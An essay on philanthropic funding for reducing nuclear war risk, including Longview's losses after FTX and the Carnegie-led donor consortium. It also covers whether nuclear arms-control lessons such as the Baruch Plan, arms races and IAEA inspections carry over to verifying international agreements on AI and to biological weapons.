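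The comparison is weak evidence of neglect, because governments also pay for work that lowers nuclear risk. 80,000 Hours counts about $1 billion a year of well-targeted government spending, and the lost $20 million is only 2 percent of that. Todd argues more convincingly that some work needs private money. A government is unlikely to pay people to lobby against its own nuclear policy, and researchers may not want to depend on a government they are criticising.

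The record of grants announced since Todd's 2024 total is too incomplete to replace it, but it shows who the main donors are. The largest is the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment. It gave $3.2 million to seven organisations in October 2025, according to its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Three months later it announced another $8.2 million for twenty organisations in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). Ploughshares, a smaller foundation, is still making grants, and the Stanton Foundation's *2024 Nuclear Security Grant Program* offered researchers between $25,000 and $90,000 each.

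Carnegie also leads a new consortium of donors. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) lists its other backers as the peace foundation PAX sapiens and two organisations with ties to effective altruism, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. The $10.2 million was to last two years. The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation joined before the second call for proposals, in spring 2026.

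Nearly 500 applicants competed in the first grant round of the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, and 12 won a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the promising proposals totaled more than $68 million, so the donors could fund about 8 percent of that amount. Donors seeking more money have an incentive to overstate how many proposals were promising. But even if only a quarter of that amount deserved support, the consortium turned away more than $11 million of good work.

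The consortium depends on Carnegie more than its list of members suggests. Carnegie paid $2.985 million of the first round, or 55 percent, according to its announcement. Longview supported ten of the twelve projects, but all the donors other than Carnegie together gave only about $2.45 million. Founders Pledge is listed as a supporter of one project, a $440,000 project on crisis communication between nuclear rivals. Carnegie paid $400,000 of that, which leaves $40,000 for Founders Pledge.

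Still, the arrangement helps applicants. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* explains that each donor keeps full control over its decisions, so one application can reach several donors, and a project that one donor dislikes may still get money from another.

### Longview and the collapse of FTX

Longview started its nuclear programme in 2022, mainly because MacArthur was leaving the field. It reasoned that good people would be available and that people working in the field might be willing to change direction. Its first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group. Most of the money was for policies to keep a conflict from escalating to nuclear war, and some was for a training fellowship and better calculations of the effects of nuclear weapons.

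Longview expected to give roughly $10 million a year if it found enough good projects. In June 2022 Toma added this to her forecast and concluded that the field would be only about $5 million a year short after MacArthur left. Her list of uncertainties included whether Longview's funding would increase, but not whether it would disappear.

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder had financed the Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker that, according to Todd, was going to supply the $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants and concentrated on AI and biological risks, so it didn't provide the money instead. Longview had about $500,000 for nuclear policy in 2023, less than a third of its first grant.

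The effective altruists who hoped to rescue a field that relied too much on one donor built a programme that relied on one even more. Longview's programme lost about 95 percent of its expected budget when FTX's funding ended without notice. MacArthur had supplied 25 percent of the Arms Control Association's budget and about 28 percent of the Center's, and it gave more than two years' notice before it stopped.

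Longtermist work in general has more money but shares this weakness. Todd wrote in 2024 that AI safety and catastrophic biological risks each received hundreds of millions of dollars a year from philanthropists. That makes individual projects easier to fund, but it doesn't protect the field if most of the money comes from a few people.

Having several donors protects an organisation only if they would stop giving for different reasons. Donors who read the same research, hold the same investments and worry about the same problems may all stop at once, much as one accident defeated several safeguards on the Goldsboro bomb.

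An EA Forum post, *Chesterton Fences and EA’s X-risks*, argues that the movement lacks protective norms that nearly all mature institutions have, which exposes it to sudden collapse through corruption or sexual scandal. Its title refers to G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence until you know why someone put it there. The collapse of FTX showed why older foundations keep a reserve, give notice before leaving a field and avoid planning around money that hasn't arrived, though these practices can seem overcautious to a donor in a hurry.

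### Old methods and new subjects

By 2026 Longview's fund supported three kinds of work: research that produces proposals officials could use at short notice, unofficial talks between rival powers, and training for people who may later work in government. MacArthur's big bet also had three approaches: developing policy proposals, improving relationships between countries, and strengthening the people in the field. Effective altruist money has therefore mostly gone to methods the field already used. The subjects have changed more, with more attention to great power war and to AI in military systems.

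Longview says its methods have strong track records of reaching decision-makers. MacArthur's evaluators found much the same, but also that reaching officials achieved little when political leaders wanted something else. Longview tries to address this by having proposals ready for when politics changes. That worked for the Harvard group in 1991, but a fund that waits for rare opportunities may go many years without a visible result, and it would probably fail a test like MacArthur's.

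So far, these funders can mostly show activities, such as studies, meetings and fellowships. The consortium's first projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to expect more. In its *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), Carnegie Corporation of New York asks applicants for a "clear, plausible link" between their work and lower risk. If the donors keep applicants' explanations of this link, they can later check which steps happened without waiting for a war that might never come. For example, they could check whether an official read a study and whether a government then changed a procedure.

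### Limiting a war after the first explosion

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth, did more to change what donors consider. Ruhl (2023) begins the organization's guide for philanthropists, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, by admitting that nobody knows how likely nuclear war is, how bad it would be or which policies prevent it. Specialists can't remove this uncertainty, because they have had almost no chance to test their theories.

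Ruhl argues that donors can still use what they know about the structure of the problem. The largest wars would do disproportionately more damage than small ones, so a donor should try to reduce total damage, not just the chance of a first explosion. Most donors and researchers concentrate on preventing that explosion. Ruhl therefore recommends more work "right of boom", a military phrase for what comes after the explosion on a timeline. This work includes keeping a small nuclear war from growing, ending it, and helping people survive it.

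The chance of an all-out nuclear war is roughly the chance of a first nuclear strike multiplied by the chance that the war then escalates. Halving either one halves the overall risk. If a hundred people are working on preventing a first strike and five on preventing escalation, one more person may well achieve more by working on escalation.

The main danger is that efforts to limit a nuclear war may make one more likely, because leaders who believe they can control a war may be readier to start it. If a measure lowers the chance of escalation by 10 percent but makes a first strike 11 percent more likely, the chance of an all-out war stays almost the same and small nuclear wars become more likely. Ruhl lists this fear among eight possible reasons why donors avoid the subject. Arguments for limiting a war can also be used to justify more weapons, as the air force did with William Kaufmann's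 plan to spare cities.

This danger is a reason to choose projects carefully, not to avoid them all. A study of how to win a limited nuclear war might encourage a leader to fire first, whereas a communication line that works after a nuclear explosion gives little such encouragement.

Ruhl published two outside reviews with the guide and described each reviewer's career, which is better than just thanking reviewers by name. James Scouras of Johns Hopkins University had been chief scientist of a Pentagon office on reducing weapons threats and had worked at RAND. He agreed with the main argument and wrote that the United States and its allies had "put all their eggs in the deterrence basket". Matthew Gentzel, who helps run Longview's nuclear programme, praised the guide but added that people with rare expertise might still find good opportunities in prevention, even though many people work on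 it.

These reviews show that a serious specialist found the argument worthwhile, but they are less useful as a test of it. Both are short and favourable, Gentzel worked for a funder with similar aims, and neither reviewer discusses whether planning for a limited war might make one more likely. Donors would have learned more from a reviewer who thought it might.

Some of the consortium's money has since gone to this kind of work. New America, a Washington think tank, and its partners received $650,000 to study how to stop escalation after a first nuclear strike, and the Atlantic Council received $680,000 for work that includes war games about limited strikes. Carnegie and Longview helped pay for both. This suggests that established donors now take the subject seriously, though Carnegie may have reached that view independently of Ruhl.

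### Advisers who lower ambitions

Lewis told 80,000 Hours that effective altruists should fund younger people and unusual bets. He warned that famous advisers can persuade a newcomer that nothing ambitious is possible.

Someone with 40 years in the field has watched many proposals fail and can explain each failure in detail. A newcomer listening to them can't tell whether a proposal failed because the idea was bad or because of who was president at the time. In the autumn of 1991, for example, a knowledgeable adviser could have said that Congress would never pay to secure Soviet weapons because it had just refused to, but the Senate approved the money soon afterwards.

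The 2024 survey fits Lewis's warning, because the most experienced specialists were more doubtful that its six policies would help much. They may have been right, but some veterans are encouraging. Adam Thomson, a former diplomat, told effective altruists that progress on nuclear risk looked "much easier than climate, AI or bio risks", because the nuclear powers already understood the danger and had negotiated many agreements. His *Is traction on nuclear risk possible?* also appealed for support for such work, so he had a reason to sound hopeful.

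Ignoring experienced people has drawbacks too. In Luisa Rodriguez's study, unarmed bombers wrongly escape an attack because nobody who knew better corrected the draft. MacArthur's experience also complicates Lewis's view, since a well-connected foundation with decades of experience made an extremely ambitious bet, then gave up the subject when the bet failed. A donor who makes unusual bets needs to be willing to keep funding the field when some of them fail.

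A newcomer can learn more from a famous adviser by asking narrower questions. If the newcomer asks "What stopped it last time, and what would have to change?" instead of "Could this work?", the adviser is more likely to give facts that a second specialist can check than to just say no. An adviser's knowledge of how a weapon or a committee works deserves a lot of trust, much more than a prediction that no future government will ever agree.

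Funders have followed Lewis's advice only in part. Carnegie gave $320,000 to the Scoville Fellowship, which prepares newcomers for careers in security policy, and $500,000 to the Rhode Island School of Design to study how new technology affects nuclear decisions. But the consortium's first 12 awards, worth $5.44 million, went mostly to universities and established research organisations. The same money could have paid for 60 of Stanton's largest grants to individual researchers. Most of those grants might have produced little, but a donor looking for unusual ideas would have had more chances to find one.

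### Working together from the start

A specialist on staff can influence which questions a funder asks. Longview hired Carl Robichaud, who had led nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation for more than a decade, and looked for a partner with different skills. It chose Gentzel, who had worked on AI and defence policy. Robichaud already knew the organisations that MacArthur was ceasing to fund, while a generalist would have needed years to get to know them. A veteran may keep funding familiar people, though, so the choice of partner matters as much as the first hire.

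Expert review costs less but usually comes too late to change how an author has framed a problem. It works best when a donor pays for enough time to check details, picks a reviewer for each topic and publishes the objections along with the author's replies. Twenty days of review at $1,000 a day would cost $20,000, less than half a percent of the consortium's first round. Adversarial collaboration, like that between Peter Scoblic and the London forecasters, is better suited to disagreements about judgements than about facts. It takes more effort from both sides, but it showed Scoblic and the forecasters that they disagreed mostly about escalation.

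This can all start before anyone builds a model. *Cruxes for nuclear risk reduction efforts*, a post on the EA Forum, lists questions that its author thinks anyone should answer before choosing a role in the field. A specialist could read such a list in an hour and object that one of the questions makes no sense, as Lewis did about counterforce and countervalue. If the specialist raised the same objection only after a study was finished, its author could lose months of work.

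The most useful specialist may come from outside the nuclear field. *Excerpts from "Doing EA Better" on x-risk methodology* criticizes effective altruists for ignoring disciplines such as disaster risk reduction and then reinventing their methods. Helping people survive the aftermath of a nuclear war is partly a problem of food, shelter and public order, and people who have managed responses to famines and earthquakes may know more about it than specialists in nuclear arsenals.

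Researchers can also ask the intended users of their work what they need. Good Growth's *Diagnosing EA Research* recommends methods from product design and ethnography, such as involving users while a project is still taking shape. Good Growth has an interest in promoting such research because it offers it to other organisations, but the London forecast shows why asking users could help. The forecast's micromorts suited friends deciding whether to leave the city, but not officials. Someone writing for officials could have learned that from one conversation before starting.

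## Whether the lessons carry over to AI and biological risks

Many effective altruists now care more about AI and pandemics than about nuclear war, so the nuclear record is most useful to them if its lessons apply to those risks too. John Steinbruner thought nuclear war, pandemics and climate change were essentially one problem, which suggests that they do. As Jeffrey Lewis explained it to 80,000 Hours, Steinbruner was talking about diplomacy rather than particular policies. He meant that each problem requires countries to pool some of their sovereignty and work with governments they dislike, so the diplomacy needed is much the same.

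That may well be right, but it gives little guidance on what an agreement should contain or how to check compliance. A nuclear weapon is a physical object that a government owns, made from material that few facilities can produce. Someone who steals a warhead has only that one, while a thief can copy a stolen AI model or grow more virus from a stolen vial.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), a study of early attempts to control the atomic bomb, lists other differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Companies develop most AI, and it is already valuable throughout the economy, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology and its commercial value was unclear. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, but nobody knows of a point at which better AI stops being an advantage. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic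 bomb does, while accidents with advanced AI can still sound far-fetched.

The number of governments that have to agree differs too. In *Is traction on nuclear risk possible?*, Adam Thomson and Paul Ingram argued that Beijing, Moscow and Washington could together greatly reduce nuclear risk, and that just the United States and China arguably controlled the future of dangerous AI. The 59 laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are in 23 countries. By this measure, AI risk resembles nuclear risk more than biological risk does, though that could change if dangerous models become cheaper to build.

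### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and proposed to give them up. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, told the other delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch's plan revised the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that spring.

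The consultants thought inspections alone would not stop a country from using a civilian nuclear industry to make bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would get a decisive lead. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. Baruch gave punishment more weight, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different plan.

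| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The international authority owns them | Private industry runs them, with licences or inspections | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Phased handover once the authority exists | Handover only in the later stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destruction within three months |
| Violations | Openness and cooperation | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each country's own law, with the Security Council veto intact |

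That December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, because the Americans didn't know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal both first, while the United States could still withdraw and keep its bombs. Gromyko's order was just as one-sided, since the United States would have disarmed almost at once.

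Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined" and doubt that better diplomacy would have prevented it. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they felt little pressure to compromise. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet secrets useful in a war.

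Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening new technology can turn a radical proposal into official policy, but that support for the policy may be shallow. Baruch's team wanted international control only on terms that required the United States to give up little. Technical experts can shape such a proposal, but they can also get the technology wrong. Oppenheimer's group hoped to "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb, but the method turned out not to work. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, so they pay more attention to how people made decisions than to the outcome.

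*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post, notes that governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and suggests that partial enforcement may be more feasible than a powerful monopoly. That is sensible, but by 1957 Stalin was dead and the American nuclear monopoly had ended, so the agency's smaller ambitions may not be the only reason it succeeded.

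The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in 1946 over the order of steps in a deal on nuclear weapons because only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal would have been easier between equals. The United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons then, so they could give up similar things at the same time.

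Two equal rivals can write fair terms more easily, but each has less time to respond if the other breaks them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries. In its illustrative scenario, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, partly because it has less and less to copy as it catches up. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

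### Races against rivals who weren't running

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, tells two stories about people who feared nuclear weapons and helped build them. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In 1939, fearing a German bomb, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an American programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. Eight months later Germany decided against building a bomb, mainly because it would come too late for the war and the materials were needed elsewhere. American spending on the bomb still rose to 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year.

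Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND in the late 1950s, when the air force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1960. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 a new secret estimate put the Soviet total at four. The United States had about 40. Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had worked "obsessively, on a wrong problem".

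Belfield's lessons for AI are that experts should make sure the rival is really racing, be careful when people insist on secrecy, and not give up their power too easily. Secrecy had helped both mistakes persist. Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, but officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why.

One reader of Belfield's post objected that this was hindsight, because not building a bomb would have been disastrous if Germany had been building one. Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible. Another reader pointed out that both stories support the same conclusion, while Belfield only briefly mentions cases that don't. For example, American officials thought the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb, but it took four years. Belfield replied that the stories were meant as a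 warning, not as a claim about which mistake is more common.

The Baruch Plan strengthens the second objection. Overestimating a rival can start an unnecessary race, but underestimating one can make people think they don't need to prevent a race. The better lesson is that accurate information about a rival is very valuable, and that people should keep checking it after a project begins. Rotblat was the only scientist to resign because Germany wasn't building a bomb, and the United States didn't slow its missile programme when the missile gap turned out not to exist.

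Better intelligence could correct the mistaken belief in a missile gap because analysts could count missiles. With AI, analysts can count chips and photograph data centres, but neither shows which models a company has trained or how capable they are. American and Chinese companies compete openly, so some kind of race does exist, but outsiders could easily be wrong about whether either government has begun a secret crash programme.

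### What inspectors measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Baker (2023) describes its inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Governments declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then count containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. They put seals and cameras on stored material so they don't have to remeasure it at every visit. The agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would use similar monitoring for AI chips.

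Even a false declaration can help, because specific claims are easier to check. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as filtering acid. The International Atomic Energy Agency cited this discrepancy when it concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards work largely because uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and because getting them in usable form is the hardest part of building a bomb. The amount inspectors need to look for is also fairly constant, because it depends on the physics of the bomb. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one.

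Inspectors did much worse at finding undeclared sites. Until the 1990s they concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb. Governments then agreed on stronger rules, called Additional Protocols, that let inspectors visit almost any location in countries that accept them. Baker found no known major failure under these rules, though an undiscovered programme wouldn't appear in that record. Inspectors still depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious sites.

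*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) matches the agency's methods with possible equivalents for AI. The last column adds how well each pair fits.

| Nuclear method | AI equivalent | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of uranium and plutonium | Registry of AI chips | Both are countable, but the number of chips needed for a given result can fall |
| Sampling for stray nuclear particles | Monitoring electricity use | Weaker: many harmless buildings use a lot of power |
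| Inspections of nuclear sites | Inspections of data centres | Similar, if inspectors can check the work without exposing the model |
| Limits on enrichment technology | Controls on chip production | Close: very few companies supply the essential parts |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the job of controlling AI chips into tracking new chips, stopping misuse of monitored chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect tracking new chips to be feasible because only ASML makes the essential chipmaking machines, TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the memory those processors need.

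Finding chips that already exist is harder. The research group Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 powerful chips. The 3.4 million chips could fill more than 300 sites of that size. As AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips, a dangerous project could fit into a smaller building, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other two tasks. Nuclear inspectors also had trouble finding hidden sites, but the amount of plutonium they were looking for wasn't shrinking.

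Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests one method using measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws during training and other work, including training hidden inside ordinary service to users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, similar to what inspectors did at missile factories, and estimates that this could be ready in under two years.

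These methods could detect forbidden training or missing chips, but they can't show whether a finished model is dangerous. Nobody has a test for that as objective as the nuclear one described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, because one missile carried three warheads and the other carried one.

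Baker is still fairly optimistic, provided that researchers find ways to check chips without revealing secrets and governments start with a modest system they can strengthen later. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, but this took time. The agency's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after its founding, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes.

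Countries may not have thirteen years to improve an AI agreement. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. In the main example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six after two years. By month 19, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, still far short of the five-year pause in one proposal. Based on the model, limiting the production of new chips as well as their use may also help.

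The agency is also an incomplete model for AI because its inspections focus on countries without nuclear weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that these countries accept inspections in return for peaceful technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will disarm. An AI version could offer other countries access to AI if they agree not to build dangerous systems. But the United States and China would have to restrain themselves too, and the mutual inspections under New START are a better model for that.

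### AI oversight in late 2026

No international inspectorate checks AI data centres yet. The European Commission has the strongest comparable powers, but they apply to companies, not governments. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it.

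A nuclear inspector checks whether material is missing, while the Commission asks whether a company has managed its model's risks properly. The second question requires more judgement, but it is closer to what people want to know. The law is narrower, since it doesn't cover military AI. According to another report in The Next Web, from October 2026, some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers tests companies run before releasing a model. If they are right, the Commission could miss dangerous work inside a laboratory, much as nuclear inspectors once missed undeclared sites.

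American oversight is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a White House accord, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later. An auditor with good access could learn much more about a model than an inspector counting chips. But the companies hire the auditors, and China has little reason to trust their findings. These audits could build the methods and precedents that Baker recommends, but they can't verify compliance with a treaty.

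### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but has no system for checking that they comply. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries each have a veto.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Researchers need dangerous microbes to develop vaccines, so an inspector who finds some still has to work out what they are for. Counting them wouldn't help much either, because a laboratory can grow a large batch of bacteria from a tiny sample, which it can't do with plutonium, and destroy the batch before inspectors arrive.

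Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. *Is traction on nuclear risk possible?* also blames the intrusiveness of inspections, and points to China's resistance when the World Health Organization investigated the origins of COVID-19. The Baruch Plan had the same problem, but it is worse in biology because so many ordinary hospitals, universities and companies would need inspecting.

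The lack of inspections also hurts countries that comply. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 and had the weapons destroyed. Belfield writes that the Soviet Union assumed the United States would cheat and, at least partly for that reason, built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This was another race against a rival that had stopped, and the United States had no agreed way to prove that it had. Inspections might not have convinced Soviet leaders, but they would have given some evidence to anyone in Moscow who doubted the threat.

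Getting information from insiders is one nuclear method that does carry over. Baker includes whistleblowers and spies among the sources that reveal secret nuclear work. Western governments learned much of what they know about the Soviet biological programme from scientists who defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

Public warnings about biological weapons are riskier than warnings about nuclear ones. A reader of Belfield's post added that Japan supposedly began its biological weapons programme because Westerners were writing about the danger and calling for a ban. A description of a dangerous germ may also contain much of what a weapon maker needs, whereas describing what an atomic bomb does doesn't help a government get plutonium. Effective altruists who study pandemics therefore have more reason to keep some of their work private, even though secrecy caused much trouble in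 the nuclear field.

### Whether newcomers still have an opening in AI

A forum contributor pointed out in 2022 that AI risk was once a young enough field for amateurs to make real contributions. Verifying AI agreements was still open to such contributions in 2023, when Baker could find no close study of what nuclear inspections could teach about it.

By June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) described "AI Verification" as a research field with technical and political branches and three major works on its open problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, from devices on the chips to interviews and other methods that rely on staff. A newcomer who wants to improve a sensor or a chip now needs the relevant engineering skills or a partner who has them.

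Generalists can still find questions that fall between specialities. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements and found that none included an analysis of the data centre size at which its checks would stop working. Gan, an economist, combined a model of AI progress with the theory of inspections, and used Anthropic's Claude to work out the algebra and write the code.

Such tools make it easier for an outsider to do technical work and to check it. An AI model could probably have told Luisa Rodriguez that aircraft carriers no longer carry nuclear bombers, because that fact is in print. It would help less with unpublished facts. AI companies keep many details of their most advanced models secret, so outsiders who study AI may have the same trouble checking insiders' claims that Carol Cohn had with the air force's target list.
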